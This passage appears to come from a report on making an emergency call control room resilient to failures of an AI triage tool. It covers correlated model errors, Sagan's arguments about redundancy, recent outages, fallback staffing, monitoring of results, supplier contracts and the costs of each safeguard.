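People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. This is a reason to consider a person as the second check, although these correlations do not measure how often a person misses the same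 calls as a model.

A service that still wants two models should choose a pair that makes different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that models whose text differed more in its underlying patterns also shared fewer errors. Even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The control room can test a pair more directly by running both models on old calls with known outcomes and counting the emergencies that both miss.

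Cheaper substitutes need testing too. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) tested a system in which several versions of one model voted on how urgently patients needed care. Although one version was instructed to put safety first, voting made the system underestimate urgency more often. Letting the versions revise their answers made the overall results even worse.

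A model's confidence may not show which of its decisions need a human check. *ELICITED* (2026) examined cases in which models gave very urgent patients one of the two least urgent ratings. Most models that made enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in the errors as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made such errors, so confidence might help show which decisions to check with some models.

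### When extra safeguards do harm

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his three main reasons.

One risk of adding a component is that it can break the others. Sagan imagines aircraft engines that destroy all the other engines in 40 per cent of their failures. If each engine has a small chance p of failing, the chance of losing all power is p with one engine, about 0.8p with two and about 1.2p with three, so a second engine makes the aircraft safer but a third makes it more dangerous than having only one. A similar problem occurred in AT&T's outage, when an automatic reset meant to keep calls moving also cut off the contractor that was still working.

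Sagan also argues that people do less when they think others will cover for them, which fits the experiments on second human checkers. Third, he says that organisations take more risks when they have a back-up. He attributes the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger partly to managers' trust in a second rubber seal, although the cold could weaken both seals. Other researchers explain that decision differently, but an organisation could take a similar risk by buying a second model for its control room and then dismissing the staff who could work without either.

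Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows a need for care, not that extra guards are useless. The result depends on how much each new guard weakens the others, and Sagan had no data on that. In the model that Bunn examined, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points from each guard's effectiveness. Bunn also tried reducing it by 15 per cent or 5 per cent of its current value. Working through these assumptions gives the following chances that at least one guard succeeds:

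| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first model is probably too pessimistic, since it seems unlikely that six guards would achieve nothing. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later used a simulation that supported two of Sagan's three ideas, but simulations also depend on the strengths that researchers assume. Bunn's better suggestion is to measure performance in exercises, which a control room could do by planting errors.

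### What happened to public bodies in recent outages

Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 12 November 2026. Axadle's *Microsoft says network capacity upgrade caused outage* reports that some police forces could not accept crime reports online. Email failed at Ireland's health service, and problems with a separate medical email system led doctors to issue some prescriptions on paper. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage.

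Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also had problems, as did ChatGPT and Claude. It is unclear whether these problems had the same cause. But a service that used Copilot every day and kept ChatGPT as its back-up could have found both unreliable on the same evening. If it kept its emergency instructions in an online Microsoft folder, it might have lost access to those as well.

Several other large American systems failed over the next few days. One technology executive told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was statistically unlikely (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026). On 18 November, officials told Congress they had found no evidence of a connection (Al-Aqidi, *America’s outages expose a crisis of trust*).

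The failures could have been separate but all linked to software updates. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations must update many systems at once. *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed a failure at the National Security Agency on updates for a flaw that AI had helped to discover. He added that some systems were not handing work to others as expected after updates. A service that updates its main system and its back-up on the same night could lose both. Updating and testing one before updating the other avoids this, but leaves the second exposed to attack for longer.

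Later that month, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disconnected some online services after detecting suspicious activity. Ministers suspected that the attackers had used AI but gave few details. According to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři s pomocí AI ochromili britské úřady. Vláda neví, kdy obnoví služby*, existing pensions and regular benefits continued, but people could not make new claims or report changes in income online. The department moved 1,400 staff to the telephones, so their usual work piled up. It also promised to backdate valid claims and drop some penalties, which protected people who could not get through.

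None of these accounts describes a public service that failed because an AI model stopped working or its supplier withdrew it. Perhaps few services depend on AI that heavily yet, or perhaps they seldom report such failures. The cases are better evidence about shared suppliers and the difficulty of working without computers.

### A fallback with enough people

When AT&T's automatic call routing failed in 2017, calls went to a back-up centre where staff asked callers for their location and transferred them by hand. The centre normally handled only a small fraction of calls, so it dropped the overwhelming majority of those it received during the outage.

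The invented control room can calculate whether it would have the same problem. It has six call-takers and receives 75 calls in a busy hour. With the AI tool, each call takes four minutes, so the six can answer 90 calls an hour. Without the tool, each call takes six minutes and they can answer only 60. The queue would grow by 15 callers an hour, or 45 in three hours. Nine call-takers could answer 90 calls an hour without the tool, so the fallback needs three more people who can start quickly.

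Staff also need to practise working without the AI tool and catching its mistakes. The control room could turn the tool off for one quiet hour a week, with managers ready to turn it back on if callers had to wait. Bruno Bossola, chief technology officer of the software company Meterian, proposes deliberately making a plausible omission in an AI summary and giving it to whoever covers for the usual reviewer. Managers can then see whether that person finds the original record, has permission to stop the process and can reach the supplier. Bossola's company sells software and his proposal is untested as a remedy, but organisations that tried it would get evidence from their own staff.

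A simpler technology can also be a good fallback. After the March outage, AT&T introduced a manual way to move emergency calls from its 4G voice service to its older 3G network. This helped it deliver most of the calls affected by an unrelated failure three days after the outage. Such a fallback works only as long as someone maintains the older technology.

### Checking results and answering alerts

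An AI tool can give dangerous ratings without showing a fault message, so the control room must also check what happens to callers. Suppose 12 people with green ratings reach hospital as emergencies each day. The model should have rated two of them red, while the other ten became ill later. If a software update triples the model's mistakes from two a day to six, the weekly total of these emergencies rises from 84 to 112. An increase that large would rarely happen by chance, so an analyst who matched calls with hospital records could notice it within a week or two.

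Reviewing ten random green calls a day would be much slower. If there are 400 green calls a day, the sample would contain an average of only 1.5 mistakes a month before the update and 4.5 after it. The sample is still useful because it can reveal mistakes that never lead to a hospital visit.

Test calls can find larger faults within minutes. The control room could play a recorded cardiac arrest call into the system every 15 minutes and check for a red rating, as long as the software cancels the ambulance the test would send. During AT&T's outage, some American call centres tried to work out what had failed by making test calls from phones on different networks and comparing their call volumes with normal levels. They did this partly because AT&T's warnings were slow and vague.

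An alert also needs a named owner, with a deputy when that person is away. AT&T's equipment raised critical alarms as early as 16 minutes after the outage began, but the company called in its technical teams one after another, and the last team was the one that found the cause. Once that team asked colleagues to reverse the faulty change, they did so in three minutes. AT&T now sends these alarms to three teams at once, though somebody must still lead the response.

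The control room should also decide in advance how many alerts are too many. Suppose its software alerts a supervisor to green calls that may need another look. Each alert takes three minutes to check and she has two hours a day, so she can check 40 a day. If there are more than 40 a day for a week and fewer than one in 20 is useful, the owner should suspend that type of alert. Until someone fixes the alert, the supervisor could spend the two hours listening to a random sample of green calls.

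The limit needs both conditions. After a train crash, alerts might double because many callers really need help, and a rule based only on volume could remove the alerts when they were most useful. The figures of 40 and one in 20 are illustrations, and there seems to be no trial of this kind of automatic limit.

### Being able to leave a supplier

Brian Honan, an Irish technology consultant, said after the Microsoft outage that organisations remain responsible for their services even when they pay someone else to run the systems. A contract can make that responsibility easier to meet. The control room should ask for:

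- notice before the supplier changes the model, with time to test the new version
- a way to turn off the AI while the phones and dispatch software keep working
- its records in a format that another supplier can use
- continued service for long enough to replace the tool

Bossola recommends asking about the off switch because an update can add AI to software that a council already uses. The notice period needs an exception for urgent security updates, which managers should test as soon as possible after installation.

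A right to leave a supplier is of little use if the service cannot judge a replacement. The control room should therefore keep its own collection of past calls with known outcomes. It could use them to compare suppliers within days and to check whether a new model is worse than the last.

### What the redesigned control room would cost

In this example, staff time costs £30 an hour and being on standby pays £5 an hour. The control room makes these changes:

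| Before | After | Yearly cost | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call-taker sees the model's rating at once. | She first records answers to three questions about breathing, consciousness and bleeding. A worrying answer sends an ambulance whatever the rating. | £46,000 | Experiments on other tasks |
| Six people work in a busy hour, with nobody to call in. | Three trained people are always on standby. | £131,000 | Official inquiries |
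| Nobody practises without the tool. | The tool is off for one hour a week, and 60 staff have two practice days a year. | £29,000 | Official inquiries and engineering practice |
| Managers look only at fault messages. | A half-time analyst compares ratings with hospital records. | £30,000 | Engineering practice |
| Nobody owns the alerts. | Test calls run every 15 minutes, and a named manager owns each alert and its limit. | £10,000 | Official inquiries and engineering practice |
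| The supplier can change the model without notice. | The contract includes notice, an off switch and help with leaving. | £15,000 | Expert advice |

The total is £261,000. If the three questions catch half of the emergencies that the model wrongly rates green, they would prevent about 365 delays a year. Some ambulances would also go to people who do not need one, which the table leaves out. The experiments on recording an answer first did not involve emergency calls, so the control room should test the questions before relying on them.

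The design does not include a second AI model. If a second model cost another £120,000 a year and 10 per cent of the downtime had a cause that affected both models, it would reduce the time without any model from 88 hours to 9.5. The control room would still need people for those 9.5 hours, and the second model might miss many of the same emergencies as the first. A second model would be a better purchase if the first often stopped or if the control room could not find standby staff.

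The existing tool saves two minutes a call, worth £365,000 a year. After the £120,000 licence fee, it appears to save £245,000, slightly less than the new safeguards cost. The control room could spend less by borrowing nurses and trainers during an outage instead of paying people to stand by, but the borrowed staff's usual work would stop, as happened at the Department for Work and Pensions.

At these prices, the tool is worth keeping only if it finds emergencies that people would miss or gets help to callers sooner. The control room could test this by turning it off for a randomly chosen 10% of hours, with the standby staff working, and comparing the results. Those hours would include about 36,500 calls a year. If call-takers did as well without the tool as with it, they would wrongly rate about 73 of those calls green when they were emergencies. If they made 50% more mistakes, the number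 would be about 110, which is a large enough difference to detect. The extra staff time would cost about £36,500, and call-takers would get much more practice than one quiet hour a week would give them.
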